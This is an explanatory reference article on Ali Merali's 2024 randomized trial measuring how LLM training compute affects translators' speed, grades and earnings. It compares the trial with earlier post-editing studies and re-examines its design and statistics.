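# How Ali Merali's translation experiment measured the effect of LLM training compute on productivity

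## The question and the experiments that came before

In the summer of 2024, the Yale economist Ali Merali ran a randomized experiment, the translation trial, to measure how much more productive professional translators become when they use AI models trained with more computation. He estimated that a tenfold increase in training computation made translators 12.3% faster, raised the grades of their work by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the grades spread), and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

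About 300 freelancers took part, working with one of thirteen large language models or with no AI. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, and can then translate, summarize or answer questions on request. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, provided the funding. According to Good Ventures' *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects* (2024), it awarded $54,650 in July 2024 for a series of randomized trials on how model scale affects human performance.

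Merali registered the trial for *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024) with the American Economic Association on 9 July 2024, before any translator had started work. The registration scheduled the fieldwork for 22 July to 9 August and called for 336 translators. It named the main outcome, productivity against the logarithm of model compute, but the detailed analysis plan stayed private, so outsiders can confirm what Merali set out to measure but not the exact regressions. A first version of the paper followed in September 2024 and a revised one in December.

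### Training compute and scaling laws

To train a language model, a developer has it predict the next token in a text (a word or a piece of one), over and over. After each batch of predictions the computer adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it predicts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that all this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple way to count them. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more when the computer works out the adjustment. So training compute is roughly

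C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training compute varies so much between models that researchers compare it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It grew by about four orders of magnitude, or ten-thousandfold, between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025, according to Merali (2025). That paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports a later experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers (the professionals trial). The models in the translation trial covered just over two orders of magnitude.

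A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by cross-entropy loss. To calculate it, they took text that the model had not seen, looked up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averaged the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, they found that

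L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C₀ is a constant. Because this is a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The loss falls by 11% every time, wherever one starts. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve has to flatten eventually, before the loss reaches zero.

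Merali asks the same kind of question as Kaplan and colleagues, but about a translator's time or earnings instead of a model's loss. An economist can't simply infer time or earnings from the loss, because there are two gaps between them.

A model's loss does not always predict its skill at a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in only 18 of them, or 39%. In the rest, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss did correspond to capability, even across different architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. But developers seldom keep their data the same between releases,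 so this finding helps little in comparing commercial models.

Translation has its own example of the gap, involving a score called BLEU. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human reference translations. It calculates the share of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in a reference, takes the geometric mean of those four shares, and lowers the result if the machine's version is too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but even a good human translator would score well below 100, because two people rarely translate a passage in the same words.

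In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) trained a three-billion-parameter model on web text and then on pairs of translated sentences. When the web text was half English and half French, training on more of it improved both BLEU and loss on English-to-French translation. With English-only web text, the loss kept falling but BLEU sometimes stalled or dropped. So even loss measured on the translations themselves was not always a reliable guide to translation quality.

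The other gap is between the quality of a draft and the time a person needs to finish it, which only an experiment with people can measure. A translator still has to read the source, judge the draft and fix it, and a draft with one well-hidden mistake can take longer to check than one with several obvious mistakes.

### Trials that compare AI with no AI

Most experiments on AI and productivity test whether access to AI helps. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the standard design. Researchers randomly assign workers to a group that may use AI or to a control group that may not. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute the difference in results between the groups to AI access.

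A well-known example is *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced professionals graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI, and participants earned more money for better grades. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and the quality of its work was 18% higher.

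Noy and Zhang also found that a third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first output unedited. Those who edited mostly did so briefly, and participants who used ChatGPT did not get better grades than raw ChatGPT output did. The result therefore depended heavily on how well GPT-3.5 wrote. A different model would probably have given a different result, but the trial could not show how different.

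That limit comes from the design. Comparing one model with no model gives a single point on a graph of productivity against compute, and estimating a slope takes at least two. The control group can't supply the second point because compute is usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, and zero has no logarithm. Taking the second point from another trial that used a newer model isn't safe either, since that trial will also have had different workers, tasks and pay. Answering the question requires a single experiment that varies the model and keeps the tasks and rules the same.

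### Correcting better and worse machine translation

Translation researchers had been running roughly similar experiments for years. They studied post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. They wanted to know whether a better machine translation system saves the translator time, and they usually measured the system's quality in BLEU points.

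Koehn and Germann (2014), in *The Impact of Machine Translation Quality on Human Post-editing*, ran a pilot with four machine translation systems and four volunteers, who were bilingual native German speakers with no professional translation experience. The volunteers corrected German drafts of 500 sentences from English news stories. Each volunteer saw every sentence once, translated by a randomly chosen system. Three of the systems had BLEU scores between 19.4 and 20.7, and editors needed about 5.4 seconds per word with each. The fourth scored 16.1 and took 6.35 seconds per word, a productivity loss of about 20%, and was the only system to differ significantly from the others. Among the top three, the system with the lowest BLEU score produced drafts that were slightly faster to correct. Speed varied far more between editors than between systems, from an average of 3 seconds per word for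 the quickest editor to almost 10 for the slowest.

Two years later, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, came closer to measuring how much productivity changes with translation quality. They hired nine professional English–Spanish translators and built nine systems of the same type. They varied the systems' quality by repeatedly halving the training data, from 14.7 million sentence pairs to 57,000. Each translator corrected four news texts of about 650 words, which mixed output from all nine systems.

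| Training sentences | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| 14,700,000 | 30.37 | 4.06 |
| 7,350,000 | 30.08 | 4.38 |
| 3,675,000 | 29.60 | 4.23 |
| 1,837,000 | 29.16 | 4.54 |
| 918,000 | 28.61 | 4.35 |
| 459,000 | 27.89 | 4.36 |
| 230,000 | 26.93 | 4.66 |
| 115,000 | 26.14 | 4.94 |
| 57,000 | 24.85 | 5.03 |

In a straight-line fit to the nine averages, each extra BLEU point saved 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.21 seconds. With the worst system, one sentence in four fell below the acceptable standard even after correction.

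Sanchez-Torron and Koehn did not report how time per word changed with the amount of training data, but it can be estimated from the same table. A line fitted to the times and the logarithm of the training data gives a drop of about 0.35 seconds per word for each tenfold increase in data, or nearly 8% of the average time (this reference's own calculation). This is the closest figure in these older experiments to Merali's, but it measures training data in sentences rather than training compute in arithmetic operations, and it comes from only nine people.

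The pattern had weakened by 2021, when the industry had moved to neural machine translation, which uses the same family of methods as today's language models and writes much more fluently than the older systems. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) tested thirteen neural systems with BLEU scores from about 25 to 37.5, mostly in the upper part of that range. Fifteen professional post-editors corrected Czech translations of eight English documents, including news, a lease and an audit report, and seventeen reviewers then revised the results.

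Better systems led to fewer changes in the text, but not consistently to faster editing. Across all thirteen systems, each additional BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more per word. Among the eight best systems, it was associated with 0.514 seconds less. Zouhar and colleagues warned against taking the second result as proof that better systems save time, and presented the two numbers as a sign of how uncertain the relationship is. They called the link between quality and editing time "weak and not straightforward". They also suggested that the neat linear relationship found in 2016 was partly due to the use of artificially weakened systems, which were spaced almost evenly from bad to good.

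Ten of their systems are especially relevant to compute because they were essentially one model stopped at different points in its training, and each further training step takes about the same amount of arithmetic. The five stopped early, after at most 73,000 steps, averaged 31.8 BLEU and 5.6 seconds per word. Five stopped after about a million steps averaged 36.7 BLEU and 5.8 seconds (again this reference's own calculation). More than thirteen times as much training produced clearly better scores but saved no time.

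Compute may still make a difference to translators. Each system's average comes from eight editors, each correcting one document, so one slow editor or long break can change it considerably. Zouhar and colleagues capped the thinking time before each edit at ten seconds per word to remove obvious interruptions, and found that the choice of filter significantly affected the results. If editors differ as much as they did in 2014, a few of them are not enough to establish whether two systems differ by 10%.

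### What Merali changed

Merali planned for 336 translators, while the earlier experiments had four, nine and fifteen. Each translator first translated a text without AI, as a measure of skill. The earlier experiments used systems that only translated, while Merali used thirteen general-purpose language models. Zouhar and colleagues had cautioned that findings about the older statistical systems might not apply to neural ones. Similarly, findings about neural translation systems might not apply to general-purpose models.

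A larger change was to replace BLEU with training compute. A BLEU score measures a system's output, so it can't be known until the system exists. Compute is an input that forecasters can project years ahead, so an estimate of how productivity changes with compute is useful for estimating what future models might do for productivity. The drawback is that compute is less directly related to the translations people work with. Two models with the same training compute can produce very different translations if one developer had better data or methods, and BLEU would capture that difference while compute would not.

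Merali also tied pay to quality by giving a bonus for good grades, as Noy and Zhang had done. Koehn and Germann had relied on volunteers, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn paid a fixed fee, and Zouhar and colleagues paid the usual professional wages, so editors in those studies lost no money if they left a clumsy sentence in. Merali's bonus gave translators a reason not to rush and let Merali combine speed and quality in one measure, earnings per minute. Noy and Zhang had cautioned that such bonuses reward fast, generic good work, whereas most office workers respond to longer-run incentives such as promotion, under which a tool like ChatGPT may be less useful.

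## How the trial was run: translators, texts, models and grading

Merali recruited the translators through the freelancing websites Freelancer and Fiverr. A third translated from English into Spanish, a third into Hindi and a third into Arabic. To qualify, translators had to have at least a year of professional experience, have done some paid translation work in the past year, meet a standard of language ability, and agree to let Merali monitor their use of AI.

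Merali reports that more than 70% of the eligible translators had at least three years of professional experience, and just over a third had at least five. On average, they rated their translation ability at 4.52 out of 5 and their fluency in the target language at 4.85. They rated their familiarity with AI translation tools at 4.15 and their skill in using them at 4.18, while the consultants, data analysts and managers in Merali's professionals trial gave themselves only about 3.6 on similar questions. The translation trial therefore mostly shows how a better or worse model affects people who already use AI, and people new to AI might respond differently.

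### One translator's path through the trial

Accepted translators began with the baseline task, for which Merali banned AI and other software. He discarded the later work of anyone whose baseline translation wasn't good enough, though he does not give the cut-off or say how many people fell below it. Because everyone did this task under the same conditions and before the other five, the cut-off should not favor one arm over another.

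The translator then did five more texts, either with one of the thirteen models or alone. Before each text, the translator did a practice task with the assigned model. These tasks let the translator find out how good the model's drafts were and let Merali check that people were following the rules. In the professionals trial, participants practiced once, before the main tasks began.

Merali says the tasks took almost exactly ten minutes each on average. That matches the average without AI, 601 seconds. The average with AI was 414 seconds, and the average across all five texts and all arms was a little over seven minutes (this reference's own calculation).

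Each translator received $10 for finishing everything, plus $2 for each text graded 6 or more out of 7. The baseline text also counted, so the maximum was $22. Six texts at ten minutes each take an hour, so the flat fee came to about $10 an hour, or less once the practice tasks and survey questions are included. Merali writes elsewhere that the $10 depended on completing all six texts to a "satisfactory" standard, which he defines as a grade of at least 2. He doesn't explain what happened to the fee if one text fell short.

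These rules affect the results because Merali's preferred measure of productivity is earnings per minute. They also affect how people work. A text graded 5.9 earned no more than one graded 2, and the average grade without AI was 4.51. A translator who usually got a 5.8 therefore had much more to gain from another five minutes of polishing than one who usually got a 4. Merali made the bonus easier to reach in the professionals trial, where a grade of at least 5 doubled the pay for a task from $15 to $30.

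### The six texts

Each text is a single paragraph. The word counts below are this reference's own.

| Text | Subject | Words |
|---|---|---|
| One | Drug prices in the United States and other rich countries | 100 |
| Two | A question to a British minister about a poor harvest | 80 |
| Three | Sponsorship deals in American college sport | 76 |
| Four | Fairness and willingness to pay property tax | 114 |
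| Five | A first-person literary passage about a past relationship | 102 |
| Six | American households' donations of money and time | 73 |

Half of the texts are summaries of economics papers. Text one comes from *Evaluating Pharmaceutical Policy Options* (Ho and Pakes, 2024), text four from *Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2024) and text six from *Charity* (Smith, 2024). All three papers are dated June 2024, weeks before the fieldwork, so the models' training data is unlikely to include published translations of these summaries.

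The texts are difficult to translate for different reasons. The economics texts contain technical phrases, such as "exogenous shocks", that have to be translated with the standard term in the other language. Text three starts in the middle of a story and mentions someone called Host without introduction, so a translator or a model could easily mistake the surname for the ordinary word. The literary passage depends on tone, and its last sentence is 57 words long.

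Merali chose the texts to cover business, academic and literary work. The translators rated them 3.53 out of 5 for similarity to the texts they translate professionally. Apart from the heavy share of economics, the main difference from ordinary work is probably length. Someone translating a forty-page contract has to keep the terminology consistent throughout and often follow a client's glossary, and a 90-word paragraph doesn't test whether a better model helps with that.

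The translators' speed looks realistic. With AI they took about 4.6 seconds per word, a figure calculated for this reference from the average length of the texts. In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's 2016 study, professionals correcting older machine translations averaged between 4 and 5 seconds per word.

Merali does not identify which of the six texts was the baseline. The appendix numbers the texts from one to six, but the regression tables number the randomized tasks from one to five, and the two lists can't be matched with confidence. The tables show that the slowest of the five tasks took almost three minutes longer than the quickest, but not which text it used.

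### Grading

Three professional translators graded each text from 1 to 7, and their scores were averaged to give its grade. The graders had more than five years of experience on average. Merali vetted them more strictly than the participants and monitored them while they graded sample tasks. Each language presumably had its own graders, since few people could judge professional work in all of Spanish, Hindi and Arabic.

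Graders could earn up to double their normal pay if their scores were close enough to the average of the other graders' scores. This gave them a reason to read carefully. If graders can't confer, their scores will agree mainly because they are judging the quality of the same translation, and someone who scores at random will usually miss the bonus.

The bonus, though, rewards graders for predicting the other graders' average score. Suppose a grader thinks a translation deserves a 7. Most texts get around 4 or 5, and the other graders may have missed what this one admired. The best guess of their average is then below 7, perhaps 6, so 6 is the safer score. For the same reason, a text that deserves a 1 may get a 2. If all the graders think this way, scores bunch toward the middle, fewer texts reach the bonus threshold, and the difference between good and bad models looks smaller than it is.

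If only one grader notices a subtle mistranslation, that grader also risks losing money by marking it down. This is a particular concern with language models because their mistakes often appear in fluent sentences. Merali does not report how closely the graders agreed, or how close their grades had to be to count as agreement.

Merali does not say in either version of the paper whether the graders knew which arm each translation came from. The graders in Noy and Zhang's trial did not know. If Merali's graders knew that a text came from the control arm or from a well-known model, their expectations could account for part of the difference in grades. Hiding the arm is easy, so Merali may well have done it without mentioning it.

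Grades also varied widely by language. After adjustment for the text and access to AI, Arabic translations scored 1.68 points below Spanish ones, and Hindi translations scored 0.58 above. The gap of 2.26 points between Hindi and Arabic is about nine times the improvement that Merali attributes to a tenfold increase in compute. Stricter grading or weaker translations in Arabic could explain it. Merali's regressions adjust for language, so the gap does not by itself distort the effect of compute on grades. But Arabic translators were much less likely than Hindi translators to earn the $2 bonus.

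### The thirteen models

Merali has not published a list of the models. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Merali names only the largest, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the graphs in the first version, Merali plotted each outcome against compute, on an axis running from about 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations, without naming the models. The largest model took somewhat more than a hundred times as much compute to train as the smallest.

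Merali gives no source for the compute values. Anthropic had not published a figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at least that value must be an estimate. Errors in the estimates would distort the measured effect of compute on productivity.

A list of the models would also show how many developers they came from and whether the larger models were also newer. Without it, nobody else can repeat the trial with the same models or recalculate the results with better compute figures. The professionals trial has the same problem. In an online summary of that trial, Merali says the models ranged from Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 did not exist in summer 2024, so the translation trial must have used a different set of models.

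Merali says little about how the translators used the models. He does not describe the website or program they worked in, or say whether they could see which model they had. Translators who knew might have checked a draft from Claude 3.5 Sonnet less carefully than an equally good draft from an unfamiliar small model.

### How many tasks, and who got which model

The registration and the paper give different numbers.

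| | Planned | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | 336 | 300 |
| Translators per language | 112 | about 100 |
| Baseline tasks | 336 | 300 |
| Randomized tasks | 1,680 | 1,500 |
| Randomized tasks with AI | 1,560 | 1,392 |
| Randomized tasks without AI | 120 | 108 |

The 1,800 tasks in the paper's abstract include the 300 baseline translations, which everyone did without AI. The other 1,500 are the experiment itself. The regressions on compute leave out the control arm and use 1,392 tasks (1,391 for grades, because one grade is missing).

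Merali does not explain why there were 36 fewer translators than planned, and he reports no dropouts. Some may have failed the baseline task or dropped out, or he may have recruited fewer people. The 1,500 completed tasks are exactly five for each of the 300 translators, so the data include nobody who stopped partway. If people did drop out and Merali excluded them, the arms could have become less comparable, because translators with a poor model or no model had more reason to give up.

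It is also unclear whether each translator kept the same model throughout. In the registration, Merali gave the individual as the unit of randomization, which suggests that each person stayed in one arm for all five texts. But he also wrote that he would split the translators equally among the fourteen arms in each follow-up task, which suggests a new draw each time. In the paper, he says only that he assigned participants to a model or to the control. Describing the professionals trial, he says that compute varied between participants, and that the translation trial had "the same design". The registration for the professionals trial has the same ambiguity, because he again named the individual as the unit and described a split in each task.

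The number of control tasks makes a new draw much more likely. If every translator had stayed in one arm and completed five tasks, that number would be a multiple of five. It is 108, so at least one translator must have worked both with and without AI. The figure comes from subtraction, but it can also be checked against the standard errors in Merali's comparison of working times with and without AI. Those errors depend on the size of each group, and they too imply 108 tasks without AI and 1,392 with it (this reference's own calculation).

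A new draw for each text fits the figures well, since dividing 300 people among fourteen arms puts 21 or 22 in each, and three rounds of 22 plus two rounds of 21 make 108. It would also explain why translators practiced before every text, as they would have had little need to practice with a model they already knew. If this reading is right, most translators worked with several different models, and about 31% were in the control arm at least once, assuming the draws were independent.

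This design lets researchers compare the same person's work with a small model and with a large one, which matters when some translators are several times faster than others. But it also lets habits carry over from one model to the next. Someone who has just corrected three excellent drafts may trust the fourth too much. And because each person contributed five results, the standard errors should account for the similarity among that person's results.

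The public part of the registration does not settle the matter, and without the private analysis plan, outsiders also can't check that Merali chose earnings per minute as his measure in advance. He calls it the preferred preregistered metric, but the public entry lists only "productivity". The field for the smallest effect the trial was designed to detect is also blank, so it is unclear how he arrived at 336 translators.

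The registration lists three primary outcomes: the effect of compute on productivity, whether that effect depends on the translator's baseline ability, and whether it depends on the complexity of the task. The December 2024 version of the paper reports the first two but not the third. Merali planned to test the third with an interaction between compute and language, apparently using language as a stand-in for complexity. He also planned to use logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, but did not name such an outcome in the public entry. The paper's regressions adjust for language but assume that extra compute helps equally in all three languages, an assumption the missing analysis could have tested.

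### What monitoring could detect

Merali could monitor the translators' interactions with their assigned models. He could in principle see whether someone used the model, what they asked it, and whether they submitted its draft unchanged. He does not report how often any of these things happened, so his estimates measure the effect of giving translators a model, whether or not they used it.

Monitoring the assigned model can't show what a translator does in another browser tab or on a phone. Detecting that would take something like screen recording, which Merali does not mention. Use of outside tools is hardest to detect in the control group, which has no assigned model to monitor. If someone in that group pasted the text into Google Translate and edited the output, Merali would see only a quick translation.

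Many of the translators would have had such tools at hand. According to *Translation Analytics for Freelancers* (2025), correcting machine output has become the default way of working in the industry, and most translation software can automatically show machine suggestions beside the text. A translator might have broken the rules by opening their usual program out of habit. The control arm averaged ten minutes per text, against seven with AI, which suggests that not everyone in it broke the rules, though a minority may have.

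If translators in the control arm secretly used outside tools, AI would look less helpful than it is. Secret use by translators who were given a model could also make the effect of training compute look smaller. A translator with a weak model has more reason to open a better one elsewhere than a translator who already has Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the weakest models would appear to save more time than they do.

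Secret use of outside tools in the baseline task could distort the measure of skill. Merali classed translators as high-skilled if they finished that text faster than the median. Someone who secretly used machine translation would probably have finished quickly and been classed as high-skilled. If the same person used outside tools again in later tasks, the size of the assigned model would have made little difference to their speed. This would produce the pattern Merali found, in which faster translators gained less from compute than slower ones. There is no evidence that this happened on a large scale, but the monitoring Merali describes could not have detected it.

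Merali gives a little more detail about compliance in the professionals trial, where participants used a custom website that tracked their use of the model. He refused to pay for work graded 0 or 1, which usually meant that the participant had ignored the instructions or shown signs of using a bot. Less than 5% of the sample fell into that category. He gives no such figure for the translators.

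## How time, grades and earnings became compute slopes

Before looking at differences between models, Merali compared all thirteen of them together with no AI. Translators working alone took 600.7 seconds per text on average. With a model they took 413.8 seconds, or 31.1% less. The control arm supplied only 108 tasks, so the size of the saving is uncertain: the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87 to 287 seconds. (The confidence intervals in this section are this reference's own, worked out from the published standard errors. They treat every task as independent, although each translator contributed several.)

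The average grade was 4.51 without AI and 4.71 with it. In the body of the paper, Merali calls this difference statistically insignificant (p = 0.148), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A second comparison in his appendix, which adjusts for the language and the text being translated, finds a larger gap of 0.244 points, with a standard error of 0.102 and a p-value of about 0.02. Grades differed a lot between languages, so a small effect of AI is easier to detect once the regression accounts for those differences. AI probably did raise grades a little, and Merali understates this result in the body of the paper.

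### Fitting a line through thirteen models

To estimate the effect of training compute, Merali fitted the same equation to each outcome, using only the 1,392 tasks done with AI:

outcome = a + b × log₁₀(C) + language + text.

Here C is the training compute of the assigned model. The language term adds a fixed amount for Arabic or Hindi compared with Spanish, and the text term does the same for each text compared with the first. Because log₁₀(C) goes up by exactly 1 when compute rises tenfold, b is the compute slope. These are the slopes from the versions with language and text included:

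| Outcome | Slope (b) | Standard error | Relative size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in seconds | −50.85 | 15.68 | −12.3% | −5% to −20% |
| Time, as a logarithm | −0.093 | 0.036 | −8.9% | −2% to −15% |
| Grade, out of 7 | +0.251 | 0.032 | +0.18 standard deviations | +0.13 to +0.22 |
| Earnings per minute | +$0.186 | $0.072 | +15.7% | +4% to +28% |

The headline figure for speed comes from the first row, where a tenfold increase in compute saved 50.85 seconds, or 12.3% of the average AI-assisted time of 413.8 seconds. Leaving out the controls for language and text barely changes the slope (−51.35), as expected if random assignment spread languages and texts evenly across the models.

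Merali also expresses the slopes per "GPT-jump", a seventyfold increase in compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. The base-10 logarithm of 70 is 1.845, so a 12.3% cut in time per tenfold increase becomes 1.845 × 12.3%, or 22.7%, per GPT-jump. This assumes every tenfold increase saves the same number of seconds. If each one instead saved 12.3% of whatever time was left, the cut would be 21.5%.

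The fitted line separates the time saved by having any model from the time saved by scale. At about 3 × 10²³ operations, near the bottom of the range, the line predicts about 480 seconds per text. With a hundred times as much compute, it predicts about 380 (this reference's own calculation). Translators working alone took 601 seconds, so even a weak model saved about two minutes, and the hundredfold increase saved a little under two minutes more.

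Translators with better models worked faster and also earned higher grades. On the fitted line, translators using the weakest models score about 4.4, slightly below the 4.5 that translators achieved alone, and those using models with a hundred times the compute score about 4.9. The difference between 4.4 and 4.5 is well within the margin of error, so there is no reason to think weak models made translations worse. But they seem to have saved time without improving the work, which would explain why the pooled gain in grades was so small. The grade slope is by far the most precise of the four, at almost eight times its standard error.

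### Seconds or logarithms

Working times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 496 seconds, more than the average. Training compute accounts for less than 1% of the variation between tasks. A randomized trial can still detect an effect, but the estimate depends on how the analyst averages the slow and fast tasks.

In the December 2024 version of the paper, Merali's appendix includes a regression on the logarithm of time (the second row of the table). The slope is −0.093, and e^−0.093 is 0.911, so time falls by about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute. With language and text left out of the regression, the slope is −0.096, also about 9%, and the p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. Merali doesn't discuss this result in the paper's text. In a later online summary, Merali describes the relationship as log-linear but repeats the 12.3% figure, which comes from the regression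 in plain seconds.

This version has the same form as the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss. Time is proportional to C^−0.04 (this reference's own conversion), and loss to C^−0.05. The exponents are presumably close by coincidence, since neither study links a model's loss to the time a translator takes.

The 9% and the 12.3% measure slightly different things. Benatia, Bellégo and Pape (2022) explain in *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* that a regression on logarithms measures the change in the geometric mean, in which a 10% change counts equally whatever the starting value. A slope in seconds, divided by the average time, measures the change in the ordinary mean, in which long tasks count for more. They give the example of two equal-sized groups, one moving from 100 to 110 and the other from 10 to 12. The average individual gain is 15%, but the overall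 mean rises by only 10.9%, because the group with the smaller percentage gain started from a much higher value.

In the translation trial, the ordinary mean of task time fell by more than the geometric mean. That could mean larger models saved a bigger percentage of the time on slow tasks than on fast ones, but the difference could also be noise, because the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

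Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found a similar gap in data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks with or without AI. AI made them 19% slower according to a regression on log time, and 24% slower according to a comparison of mean times. METR had also tried several estimators in its own report, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), and judged the results similar. Lijo prefers comparing mean times because it gives managers the share of total hours a tool saves.

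By that standard, 12.3% is a reasonable headline figure for a translation agency, but unusually long recorded times can distort it more than the 9%. If a translator took a phone call and left a task open for forty minutes, that task would count as much as six ordinary ones, and Merali mentions no cap on recorded times. The 9% is also the figure to compare with his trial of professionals, because he used log time there. That trial found a drop of about 6%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

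The choice between seconds and a logarithmic scale matters more for forecasts. To estimate AI's effect on the American economy, Merali extends the trend to models trained with 10³⁰ operations, more than ten thousand times as many as the largest model in the trial. At that point, the line in seconds puts working time about 64% below the trial's AI-assisted average, while the logarithmic version puts it about 39% below (this reference's own calculation). Within the range Merali tested, the two fit the data almost equally well.

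### Earnings per minute

Merali used earnings per minute to measure productivity, as Noy and Zhang had. He reports that it averaged $1.18 and rose by $0.19, or 16.1%, for each tenfold increase in compute. The unrounded slope in his table gives 15.7%. He gives the p-value as 0.001, but the slope and standard error in the table imply about 0.01, which is still statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%.

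Quality affects this measure only through the $2 bonus for a grade of at least 6. An improvement from 3 to 4 therefore earned nothing extra in Merali's trial, whereas one of Noy and Zhang's pay schemes paid a dollar for each grade point. The difference matters most for the Arabic translators, whose grades with AI averaged roughly 3.4, compared with 5.1 in Spanish and 5.7 in Hindi. If grades within each language followed a bell curve, about 17% of the Spanish texts, 37% of the Hindi texts and fewer than 1% of the Arabic texts would have earned the bonus (this reference's own estimate). Raising the average grade by a quarter point would add about seven percentage points to the Spanish share and ten to the Hindi share, but almost nothing to the Arabic share, so Arabic translators could gain from a better model only by working faster.

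The average of $1.18 a minute is hard to reconcile with the pay rules. One-sixth of the $10 fee is $1.67, so a translator earned $3.67 for a text with the $2 bonus. At the average AI-assisted time of 6.9 minutes, total pay divided by total minutes could not have exceeded $0.53, even if every translation had earned the bonus. To earn $1.18 a minute, a translator would have to finish a text in just over three minutes with the bonus, or in 85 seconds without it.

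The most likely explanation is that Merali calculated earnings per minute for each task and then averaged the results, which lets one very quick task dominate the average. Suppose two texts each pay $3.67, and a translator finishes one in 1 minute and the other in 13. The average time is 7 minutes, and total pay divided by total time is $0.52 a minute. But the translator earned $3.67 a minute on the first text and $0.28 on the second, and those rates average $1.98.

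A rough calculation supports this explanation. The standard errors in the log-time regression imply that individual times typically differed from the geometric mean by a factor of about three. If the logarithms of the times followed a bell curve with that spread, averaging task by task would give a figure about four times as high as dividing total pay by total time. With the bonus rates estimated above, the task-by-task figure would be about $1.17 (this reference's own calculation). The assumptions are too crude to expect such a close match, but the result shows that the pay rules and the $1.18 can both be right. Merali does not publish the formula, so he may instead have credited pay to tasks in some other way.

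The same thing happened in the professionals trial, where the pay rules make it clearer. Every task of acceptable quality paid a base rate of $15, and the control group took 26.7 minutes on average, or $0.56 a minute. Merali reports $0.98 before adjusting for profession and task. In the same unadjusted comparison, AI cut the average time by only 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet raised base earnings per minute by 50%. He writes there that earnings per minute is "functionally the inverse of time taken". That is true for a single task, but averaging earnings per minute across tasks gives a different figure from dividing the base rate by the average time.

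Very quick tasks seem to have been most common in Hindi. Hindi translators with AI were 29 seconds faster than Spanish ones on the ordinary mean but 43% faster on the geometric mean, which suggests that many very short times were offset by some long ones. They also earned $1.48 more per minute than Spanish translators. Since Arabic and Spanish translators each earned about $0.70 a minute, the Hindi third of the sample accounts for roughly 60% of overall average earnings per minute (this reference's own calculation). Some of these translators may have accepted a draft after a quick glance, but Hindi translations still received the highest grades.

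Averaging in this way can occasionally reverse a result. In *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019) construct an example in which a change lowers the pooled rate from 64% to 54% but raises the average of individual users' rates from 50% to 67%. A reversal is unlikely here because larger models cut average time and raised grades, so dividing total pay by total minutes would almost certainly show a gain too. Before any change in bonuses, a 12.3% cut in time would let translators finish 14% more texts per minute. The 16.1% is plausible as a rough size, but it comes from an average weighted mostly toward the quickest tasks, many of them in Hindi.

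### Did less skilled translators gain four times as much?

Merali says in the abstract that the gains from more compute were four times larger for lower-skilled workers. To test this, he let the compute slope differ between translators who were faster than the median on the baseline task (high-skilled) and those who were slower (low-skilled). For each tenfold increase in compute, high-skilled translators saved 20.8 seconds per text and low-skilled translators saved 90.2. The difference of 69.4 seconds is statistically significant (p = 0.017).

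Merali reports these savings as 4.9% and 21.1%. Both are percentages of about 427 seconds, the average time over all 1,500 tasks, including those done without AI. The 12.3% for the whole sample instead uses the AI-assisted average of 414 seconds. But Merali's regression that leaves out language and text implies that, with a model of average compute, the fast group took about 233 seconds per task and the slow group about 600. The savings in that regression were 22.7 and 89.2 seconds, or about 10% and 15% of each group's own time (this reference's calculation).

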